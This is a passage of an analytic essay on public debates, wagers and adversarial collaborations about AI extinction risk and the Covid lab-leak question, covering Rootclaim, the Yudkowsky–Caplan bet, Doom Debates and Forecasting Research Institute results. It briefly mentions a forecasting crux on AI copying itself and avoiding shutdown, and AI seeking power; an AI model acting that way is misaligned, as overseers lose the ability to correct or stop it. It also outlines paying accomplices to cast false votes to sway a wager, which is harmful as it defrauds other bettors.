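Supporters who vote honestly count the same in both votes, so bringing them doesn't help much in an even bet. Unfortunately, a handicap can make it worthwhile. Suppose 400 people are evenly split, and one side brings 100 loyal supporters who will never switch, so it starts at 60 percent. If 10 percent of everyone else switches, the side loses 20 people, gains 20, and stays at 60. Under the formula, a side that starts at 60 percent can lose 2 points and still break even, so this side beats the line by 2 points even though it persuaded no more people than its opponent.

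False first votes are cheaper. In an audience of 400 that really favours a resolution 67 to 33, the majority has 268 supporters. If 13 of them vote against the resolution first and for it afterwards, they roughly cancel the expected fall of 3.4 points. If each accomplice cost $100 including the ticket, an invented figure, a bettor could spend $1,300 to turn a probable loss of $10,000 into roughly an even bet. The newsletter that suggested this trick to Soho Forum voters had no bet to win, so a bettor would have more reason to organise it properly.

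Audience members could also bet. Someone with $50 on the result has a reason to vote the way that helps them win the bet, whatever they thought of the arguments.

An organiser could collect the first votes when people buy tickets, before anyone announces a wager. Better still, the bettors could pay a panel of randomly chosen strangers to watch, without telling them about the bet. The panel would need to be large, because even if 400 people vote twice and 9 percent switch, the margin of error is about 3 points, nearly as large as the handicap in the Munk example.

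### The Rootclaim debate

In a judged wager, the bettors have to persuade only a few judges, who can take their time. The best-documented example is about the origin of Covid. Saar Wilf's project Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, took up its $100,000 challenge. Alexander, who held the stakes in escrow for a $1,000 fee, describes the wager in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024).

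Wilf and Miller agreed on two judges, an entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each got $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half, then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other. Both judges decided for Miller, who argued that the virus had spread to people from animals at a market.

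Miller was risking a large part of his net worth. He thought each judge had about an 80 percent chance of siding with him, and put the chance that both would go against him at 4 percent. That calculation treats the judges' mistakes as independent. If the judges always agreed, his chance of losing would be 20 percent, five times as high. His expected winnings before costs would be $60,000 either way, assuming a split decision returns the stakes.

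Two prediction markets show the difference between winning a debate and being right. The market on who would win began at 70 to 30 in favour of the lab leak, then moved towards Miller as the videos came out. The market on whether the virus had leaked from a lab fell only from about 70 to 60 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. Alexander suggests that traders may have thought Miller was a great debater who was wrong, or that most of them may not have watched. Alexander moved from about 50 to 90 percent in favour of a natural origin, a likelihood ratio of 9, but he had heard all the arguments.

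Wilf thought the judges had got it wrong. He worried, among other things, that Miller's extraordinary debating skill could have outweighed the evidence. He had some reason to worry, since Miller seemed to remember every study and had slides ready for each objection. But Wilf also conceded that Miller probably knew the subject better than anyone in the world, which is different from being able to argue either side. Alexander thought Wilf's evidence had simply failed to hold up under cross-examination.

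Wilf also complained about the numbers. Miller put the chance that a lab leak would first appear at the market at 1 in 10,000. Wilf avoided such extreme figures because any argument might contain a mistake, and gave odds of 1 in 20 on a point where he said he could have claimed one in a million. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) argues that judges who couldn't decide between the sides had averaged the two sets of numbers, which favoured the more extreme one. The judges said they had not relied only on the calculations, and one doubted that the method was appropriate. Still, any judge who does average the numbers gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. Miller also showed a slide multiplying about twenty improbabilities to get odds of roughly 1 in 5 × 10²⁵. Alexander later accepted, in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, that Miller's most extreme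 odds were entirely a joke at Rootclaim's expense.

The verdict didn't change Wilf's mind, and Rootclaim's next analysis put an even higher probability on a lab leak. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a claim and thinks the judges have a 90 percent chance of being right should drop to 50 percent if the judges reject it. Someone who doesn't move must think the verdict was worthless as evidence. Yet Rootclaim tells challengers that anyone truly confident should expect "a far better than 50% chance" of winning before competent judges.

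Other bettors prepare their excuses in advance. Steve Kirsch, an entrepreneur who wrongly maintains that Covid vaccines killed more people than they saved, had his own judged debate with Wilf, for a stated $3.3 million. Before the verdict, Kirsch wrote in *The $3.3M debate* (2025) that Wilf "could still win if he confuses the judges".

Rootclaim has since changed its format so that debates start with about a month of written argument, with comments from the judges throughout. The word limit drops by 30 percent each round, which should help with Hotez's complaint about opponents who keep adding claims. A live debate follows, in which neither side can introduce new information unless the judges ask for it or both sides agree.

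Alexander wanted more debates like this one, but thought it had worked mainly because of the judges. The stakes were high enough to pay for good ones, and intelligent people were still undecided about the question. He thought a debate about whether the Earth is flat would have no suitable judges, because sensible people have already made up their minds and anyone who hasn't is probably a poor judge.

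AI risk passes that test, but the terms of the bet would need care. Rootclaim's judges decide which of two hypotheses is more likely, so a sceptic would win a bet on "Will AI cause human extinction?" even if the judges put the risk at 40 percent. The two sides would have to argue about a threshold instead, such as whether the risk is above 5 percent. The judges would also have no fact about the past to uncover.

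### Bets on the end of the world

Bets on what actually happens don't depend on judges or audiences, but a pessimist who bets on extinction in the normal way can lose the stake and can never collect winnings.

In January 2017 Yudkowsky and Caplan got around this by reversing the order of payment. According to his announcement, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have been able to use the $100 before the world ended.

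The bet covers less than existential risk, because Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, even if machines have taken permanent control of everything else.

The probability of doom implied by the odds depends on interest rates. Without interest, the bet breaks even if the chance of doom by 2030 is 50 percent. If money safely earns 2 percent a year above inflation, the break-even chance is about 35 percent. At 5.5 percent, $100 would double by 2030, so Yudkowsky should take the money even if he sees no danger. Caplan therefore described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

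The price of the bet doesn't show what Yudkowsky believed, either. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. Yudkowsky joked that he was trying to use Caplan's record to save the world, and added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. Sumner acknowledged that two prominent people going on record could be worth something. Another reader thought the sums were too small to signal sincerity.

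Greg Colbourn, who also expects disaster, later took the pessimist's side of a €10,000 bet, which he thought was large enough to attract attention that a smaller bet would not. He then offered to bet as much as $250,000. With sums like these, though, the optimist needs to know that the pessimist will pay, and Colbourn said that at worst he could sell a rental house.

Colbourn found repayment hard to guarantee. Someone had told him that a contract with his house as collateral probably wouldn't be enforceable. Escrow would need a custodian both sides trusted and would tie up his money, defeating much of the purpose of paying a pessimist early. He preferred to rely on his public reputation, which he valued at more than the bet, but accepted that strangers might not. Someone who expects the world to end soon also has little reason to save, which raises the risk of default. Making the payments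 as donations would simplify things, but one side would still have to trust the other to pay later.

A reader of Caplan's post described a bet with Yudkowsky that gets closer to the disagreement than Caplan's own bet, which Caplan can win simply because nobody builds a dangerous machine before 2030. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates superintelligent AI that isn't aligned and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the reader breaks even if the chance of that is 1 percent.

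### What a stake does to a refusal

Rootclaim argues that when only one side will risk money, onlookers have "a very strong tool" for telling which side is more confident, and therefore more likely to be right. It modelled its challenge on James Randi's offer of a million dollars to anyone who could demonstrate paranormal powers in a laboratory. A real psychic could expect to pass Randi's test, but someone who is right about Covid or AI can still lose a debate, as Rootclaim itself says when explaining its defeat.

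A refusal may also just reflect how much money someone has. If people value every doubling of their wealth equally, someone with $200,000 should accept an even bet of $100,000 only if they have at least a 63 percent chance of winning, while someone with $100 million needs barely more than 50 percent. Wilf had sold a company to PayPal for $169 million, so the same stake meant far less to him than to Miller. Rootclaim will accept stakes as low as $10,000 from people already involved in public debate on the question. It suggests that others pool their money or crowdfund the stake, though crowdfunding helps people who have followers more than people who have only a good argument.

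A large offer costs little to make if nobody accepts it. A Holocaust denial group once offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust had happened. When an Auschwitz survivor came forward, the group rejected his evidence, and he had to sue to get the money. As Alexander points out, without the courts the group could have kept citing the unclaimed prize as proof that no evidence existed. A large offer can also bring an obscure challenger attention that the argument alone would never have attracted.

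Rogan and others pledged money to get Hotez to debate Kennedy, and the total grew to $2 million, according to the AMA interview. Rogan had promised the money to charity whoever won, so it was not a wager. Fortune reported Ackman's view that a public debate would be the only way to reveal the "truth", but the pledges rewarded only Hotez's presence. They also made his refusal look worse, since he now seemed to be depriving a charity as well as avoiding an argument. A big enough pledge can make refusing damage a better-known speaker's standing more than accepting would, without making the debate a better way to find the truth.

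The vaccine scientist Paul Offit faced similar offers. In *RFK, Jr.’s cronies offered global vaccine expert Dr. Paul Offit $1 million*, Offit (2025) says that he turned down $50,000 from Kennedy's representatives and later $1 million from Kirsch, because it doesn't matter what either side says in a debate. Refusing the larger sum shows how strongly he objected to taking part, but an onlooker who suspected fear could conclude that he was very afraid. Repeated challenges can also lower the challenger's standing, at least among scientists. Science-Based Medicine, for example, refers to Kirsch as Steve "debate me, bro!" Kirsch.

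Some offers to bet put little pressure on anyone. The LessWrong commenter who defended Yudkowsky's public speaking guessed that a poll would place Yudkowsky in the top tenth of the population and above the median LessWrong participant. The commenter was willing to bet on the result but didn't want to run the poll. The offer was weak evidence of confidence because it named no stake and nobody planned a poll. Others could ignore it without looking cowardly, but it did turn a vague argument about charisma into a prediction that a survey could check.

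## The case for debating in public, and formats meant to do better

A public debate about AI risk can be worth holding even if its result is almost worthless as evidence. Its defenders can point to benefits for the audience and the speakers, most of which don't depend on the right side winning.

Few people will read a book arguing that AI will kill everyone, and fewer will then read one arguing the opposite. A debate gives them both cases in an evening. It also brings together the two sides' audiences. Someone who follows LeCun may know the pessimists' arguments only from his summaries, and a debate may be the first place they hear Bengio make those arguments himself.

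An opponent also asks questions that a friendly host leaves out. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira complains that prominent people use "friendly media platforms" to spread weak arguments. If a commentator has no answer to an obvious objection, followers may not notice for years, because nobody they listen to raises it. They are much more likely to notice if an opponent raises it on stage and the commentator changes the subject.

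Debates put predictions on record too, in front of someone with a reason to remember them.

Shapira's main aim is to create "common knowledge" that serious people treat superintelligence as an urgent risk. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. A politician who privately worries about extinction may stay quiet if colleagues seem to find the idea absurd. A well-known debate can change what that politician expects colleagues to think, even if it changes nobody's estimate of the risk.

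An audience that sees experts disagree about the risk gets an accurate impression, because informed people do disagree about it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the mean estimate of the risk was 16.2 percent and the median was 5 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

### Which benefits survive a misleading result

A public debate puts speakers' predictions on record, so anyone can check them later, whoever won the vote. But speakers can also put predictions on record without a debate, as LeCun, Tegmark and Mitchell did in interviews before the Munk debate.

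A debate also shows that people disagree, even if the wrong side wins. But it can mislead people about the size of each camp, because having the same number of speakers on each side suggests an even split.

Making speakers answer objections is less valuable if listeners can't tell a good answer from a confident evasion. The experiments with known answers suggest that telling them apart is hard without evidence to check. A recording helps because specialists can examine the answers afterwards, but many people who watched the debate will never see the corrections.

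If listeners move towards whoever performs better, a bigger audience could even do harm, because more people would change their minds for a bad reason. A defender can reply that most people would otherwise get their views from headlines and short clips, and that hearing two hours of argument with an opponent present is better. That is probably right for newcomers, but these events may not attract many. At Soares's Harvard talk, 73 of the 89 people in the main analysis had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments.

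Doom Debates' own figures also suggest that reach is hard to build. In a 2025 conversation published as *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira told the hosts of another podcast that his show had just passed 30,000 watch hours a month and was doubling about every three months. Another year at that rate would have taken it to 480,000 a month. His 2026 fundraising page lists a little over 20,000 watch hours a month on YouTube, plus 10,000 podcast downloads.

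According to the page, Shapira would also count it as success if everyone had a thoughtful position on extinction, "ideally one that doesn't dismiss it as meaningless or <1% chance". Hanson puts the chance below 1 percent, so a debate that persuaded the audience to agree with him would fail by that standard, however good his arguments were. Donations add to the pressure on the show. According to Doom Debates' *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*, viewers have given it more than $250,000, including $200,000 from one person. Shapira takes no income from the show, but it would struggle to keep its donors if it concluded that the danger was small.

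Shapira openly admits that his guests' views change little. At the time of that conversation, his "greatest victory" was a guest who had raised their estimate by 5 percentage points. Each side's audience usually thinks its own side won. Shapira believes that undecided listeners shift a little with every episode, but he gave no figures. He has changed his own mind at least once. After talking to the AI researcher David Duvenaud, he became more worried that people could gradually lose their economic power without any sudden AI takeover.

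Eneasz Brodski, one of the other podcast's hosts, cited the public debates about atheism in the 2000s as a precedent for slow persuasion. He thinks they rarely converted anyone on the night but helped change American attitudes to religion over time. Brodski himself started out defending belief in God and changed sides over months, not in a single conversation. His account is plausible, but attitudes to religion have changed for many reasons, and nobody knows how much the debates contributed.

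### Taking status away from the debaters

Some organisers think they can keep these benefits and get better arguments by changing the format. In *Debate experiments*, Nathan Young starts from the theory that debates go badly because speakers have to protect their status and so can't admit mistakes.

Young first tried stronger moderation at The Curve, an AI conference, where he gave each speaker blocks of time to control the discussion. One debate was between Daniel Kokotajlo and Sayash Kapoor. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Kapoor co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will bring gradual change, as electricity did. Young thought this debate was solid but not spectacular. In the other debate, Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil arrived without really understanding each other's position and weren't very interested in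 being moderated. Both debates took a long time to reach the main disagreement.

At LessOnline, Young tried a mock royal court. A king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it for about ten minutes, and a fool asked questions. He thought the knights cared less about defending their positions than speakers in an ordinary quick debate would have. That may be because it was partly a role-playing game, as he says.

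He was happiest with a panel on the future of the Democratic Party. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessOnline, was the only questioner, and the panel's job was to tell him what he wanted to know. To protect Habryka's time, Young asked him whether he was interested when a panellist was about to answer a question from the audience. He wasn't, so the panel moved on. At another point the room sat in silence while Habryka thought.

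This moves status from the speakers to the questioner. A panellist who concedes a point is helping Habryka instead of losing to a rival, so conceding should be less embarrassing. But the discussion is limited by the questioner's blind spots. For a debate on extinction, it would also be hard to find a questioner both camps trusted to decide which questions matter.

Young then moderated a discussion of China between Steve Hsu and Noah Smith, which he thought lacked someone to pin Hsu down on specific facts. He concluded that the most important thing is a good investigator, someone who knows the subject and makes speakers deal with difficult questions. His example is Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate in which Hotz and Yudkowsky found a crux. Young would now choose the investigator before the panel. He also suggests that speakers talk beforehand to find out exactly where they disagree, which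 might have helped Ball and Weil.

These were informal trials, and Young judged them mainly by whether they interested him. Nobody tested whether the audience's beliefs became more accurate.

### Voting challengers off

At the June session at LessOnline, Shapira (2026) gave each of his three claims about 15 minutes. Audience members had flags, and when half the flags were up, his producer called the next challenger. Flags ended at least six of the ten turns, after about two to five minutes.

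Flags could get a challenger voted off, but nobody could vote Shapira off. He told the audience that some flags were probably a reaction to his own answers, so a challenger could be voted off because Shapira's answers were dull.

The rule rewards points that are quick to make and easy to like. A challenger named Ishan argued that a new AI starts with no goals at all, so there is no reason to expect it to secretly want to kill people, and he asked for evidence to the contrary. Shapira had barely begun to answer when the flags went up, so the audience missed his reply to one of the session's most important questions.

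Young enjoys this format, which comes from the YouTube channel Jubilee, because it covers many arguments quickly. But he thinks its main flaw is that voters often remove good debaters for making arguments the voters disagree with. The inventor Duncan Haldane built a gentler alternative, a light worn on the head that audience members turn green when interested and red when bored. Young would give these lights only to a few trusted people, because he thinks large groups have poor taste.

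Replacing challengers did help expose a gap in Shapira's third claim, that even aligned AIs would lead to a lethal outcome. A single challenger might have let the matter drop, but three pursued it in turn. William objected that the first aligned superintelligence would have a month or more to stop any rivals from appearing. Ishan returned and questioned how so many people could ever get a superintelligence, and then Marius pointed out that Shapira was assuming something he needed to prove. By the end, Shapira had made clear that he assumed at least five competing centres of power. Asked whether a single winner was more likely, he said he hadn't thought about it and "could go either way".

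Debate on the first claim, that "godlike" AI is coming soon, was less productive, and much of that round was about what words meant. One challenger didn't expect it until 2032, which Shapira counted as soon. He told another challenger that even 2050 would be "pretty soon".

### Writing, and looking for cruxes

A written exchange can demand a lot of reading. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group calls its biggest difference with Kapoor's side "paradigmatic" and says its strongest response is its "entire corpus", which would take a reader weeks to judge. Kapoor's side sees a similar difficulty, and its guide to AI as Normal Technology has a section on why it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

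Double crux is a method meant to narrow the argument. Each person names their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their conclusion if they changed. The two then look for a crux they share but disagree about, and discuss that instead of their conclusions. This is easier in private, because people who say in public what would change their mind show a hostile audience where to attack.

In his public debates, Shapira spends more than half of his speaking time restating the guest's position. He says establishing what it is can take the whole two hours, which leaves little time to disagree. Brodski suggested concentrating on a guest's one or two biggest objections. A reader of the Doom Debates fundraising page made another good suggestion, to end every debate with each side saying what evidence would change its mind, then publish the answers and return to them later. Shapira said he would try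 it with some guests.

### Eight weeks of adversarial collaboration

The most thorough attempt to find cruxes about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on a shared task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. Their task was to find questions, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030, whose answers would most change each group's estimate of the risk.

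| | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Same question, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
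| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

All the estimates are medians. Very bad outcomes include extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being.

How much the groups converged depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, it shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9. But the worried group's median estimate started at 250 times the sceptics' and was still about 167 times theirs at the end. The worried group's odds fell by a quarter, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. In the earlier model with t at 0.2, one debate between equals should move a listener's odds by about as much. With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest estimate, so one or two people could have moved it. Many participants also said their changes weren't due to arguments they had heard during the project.

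One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said a real demonstration would make them more worried. If nobody found such abilities after years of progress, the worried group would worry less. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for a typical pair.

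An invented example shows why even a good crux can do so little. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20 percent, and would move to 24 percent if METR found the abilities and 16 percent if it didn't, with both results equally likely in their view. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent, sees a 5 percent chance of the finding, and would move to 1 percent if it happened. The finding would raise the sceptic's estimate eightfold, but the gap would grow from about 20 points to 23, even though both people had responded sensibly to the same evidence. Only a negative result would narrow the gap, to about 16 points.

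The Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, no single question is likely to remove much of the disagreement, because if one could, they would already disagree less. For example, a sceptic who thought METR would probably find dangerous abilities, and that this would be alarming, should already be alarmed.

A more basic obstacle to finding a shared crux was that the worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways. Answering one group's question would often not change the other group's views. Near-term economic effects, which come up constantly in public debates, were not a strong crux for either group.

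The groups also viewed history differently. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. It also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the results suggested that this may come from the positions themselves rather than from taste. Sceptics can rely on the lack of any precedent, whereas anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will come.

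The institute has since looked for better questions. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts link forecasting questions in a branching diagram, a simplified network of probabilities, to identify the most informative ones.

### Whether anything has brought the camps closer

The clearest progress since then came from a private meeting. In July 2025 the think tank CSET hosted a two-day workshop attended by Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement based on conversations there, at The Curve and elsewhere. Authors from both camps revised it until they were satisfied. Young suspects that debates are useful mainly for starting discussions at conferences, and this statement is some evidence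 that those discussions are valuable.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement between two camps that expect very different futures. Both accept that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, and that governments should watch for secret, rapid improvement of AI by AI.

Some of the other points of agreement are less impressive. Both camps agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI within ten years would not be normal. They disagree about whether it will arrive by then, so neither side gives anything up by accepting both statements. The median forecasts of the three *AI 2027* authors were 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and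 his co-author Arvind Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Both camps thought AI would probably still be unable to discover new science on its own in early 2029. But AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics by December 2026, so that forecast looks poor unless mathematics doesn't count as science.

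*Common Ground* mostly revealed agreement that already existed. Other attempts to produce agreement have had little success. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments for four months. Neither side materially changed the other's views. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares optimists' and pessimists' arguments on Lex Fridman's podcast and finds that they differ mainly about how the world works and what will happen, not about morals. That is somewhat encouraging, because evidence can in principle settle such disagreements, but the analysis deliberately doesn't judge which arguments are sound.

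| Format | What it changes | What it may still reward | Known movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questioner | One person decides what matters | Pleasing the questioner | Not measured |
| Voting challengers off | The audience controls speaking time | Quick, popular points | Not measured, though Shapira clarified a claim |
| Written exchange | More time, exact quotation | Stamina | Pinker and Alexander still disagree |
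| Private workshop | No audience | Wording vague enough for both sides | Found agreement on the next few years |
| Adversarial collaboration | Weeks of work on a shared task | Patience | 25% to 20%, and 0.10% to 0.12% |

### What a failure to converge shows

A failure to converge counts against a format if another format would have brought the same people to agree. There are good reasons to doubt that this was true of the adversarial collaboration. Its participants put in many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. The researchers had also recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so anyone already persuaded by the usual arguments was less likely to qualify.

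Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't often convert the participants either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had designed studies with their opponents. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, though many came away with a more nuanced view. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Unlike the people arguing about extinction, these scholars could run new experiments to test their disagreement. All of them had finished or nearly finished their projects, so the sample leaves out less successful collaborations.

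A reader of the institute's results concluded more harshly that if a long argument fails to move intelligent people chosen for their forecasting records, that is an "extremely strong signal" that the argument isn't good enough. The reader added that worried people have more to lose by changing their minds, because their work feels enormously important if they are right. This is a fair challenge to the pessimists, but superforecasters earn their records on questions that resolve fairly soon, and the institute itself asks how far success on questions about 2030 should make anyone trust a forecast for 2100. The sceptics also failed to persuade the experts, who had presumably thought about AI for longer.

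Convergence would be a poor goal in any case, because people can converge for bad reasons. One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. If participants partly follow their peers, a format could bring everyone to an estimate of 5 percent through social pressure and still appear to have made progress.

A better test is whether people can say what would change their minds, and then change them when it happens. Most of the institute's questions resolve by 2030. If METR finds the dangerous abilities and the sceptics barely change their views, what they called a crux wasn't one. The same goes for the worried group if METR doesn't find them.
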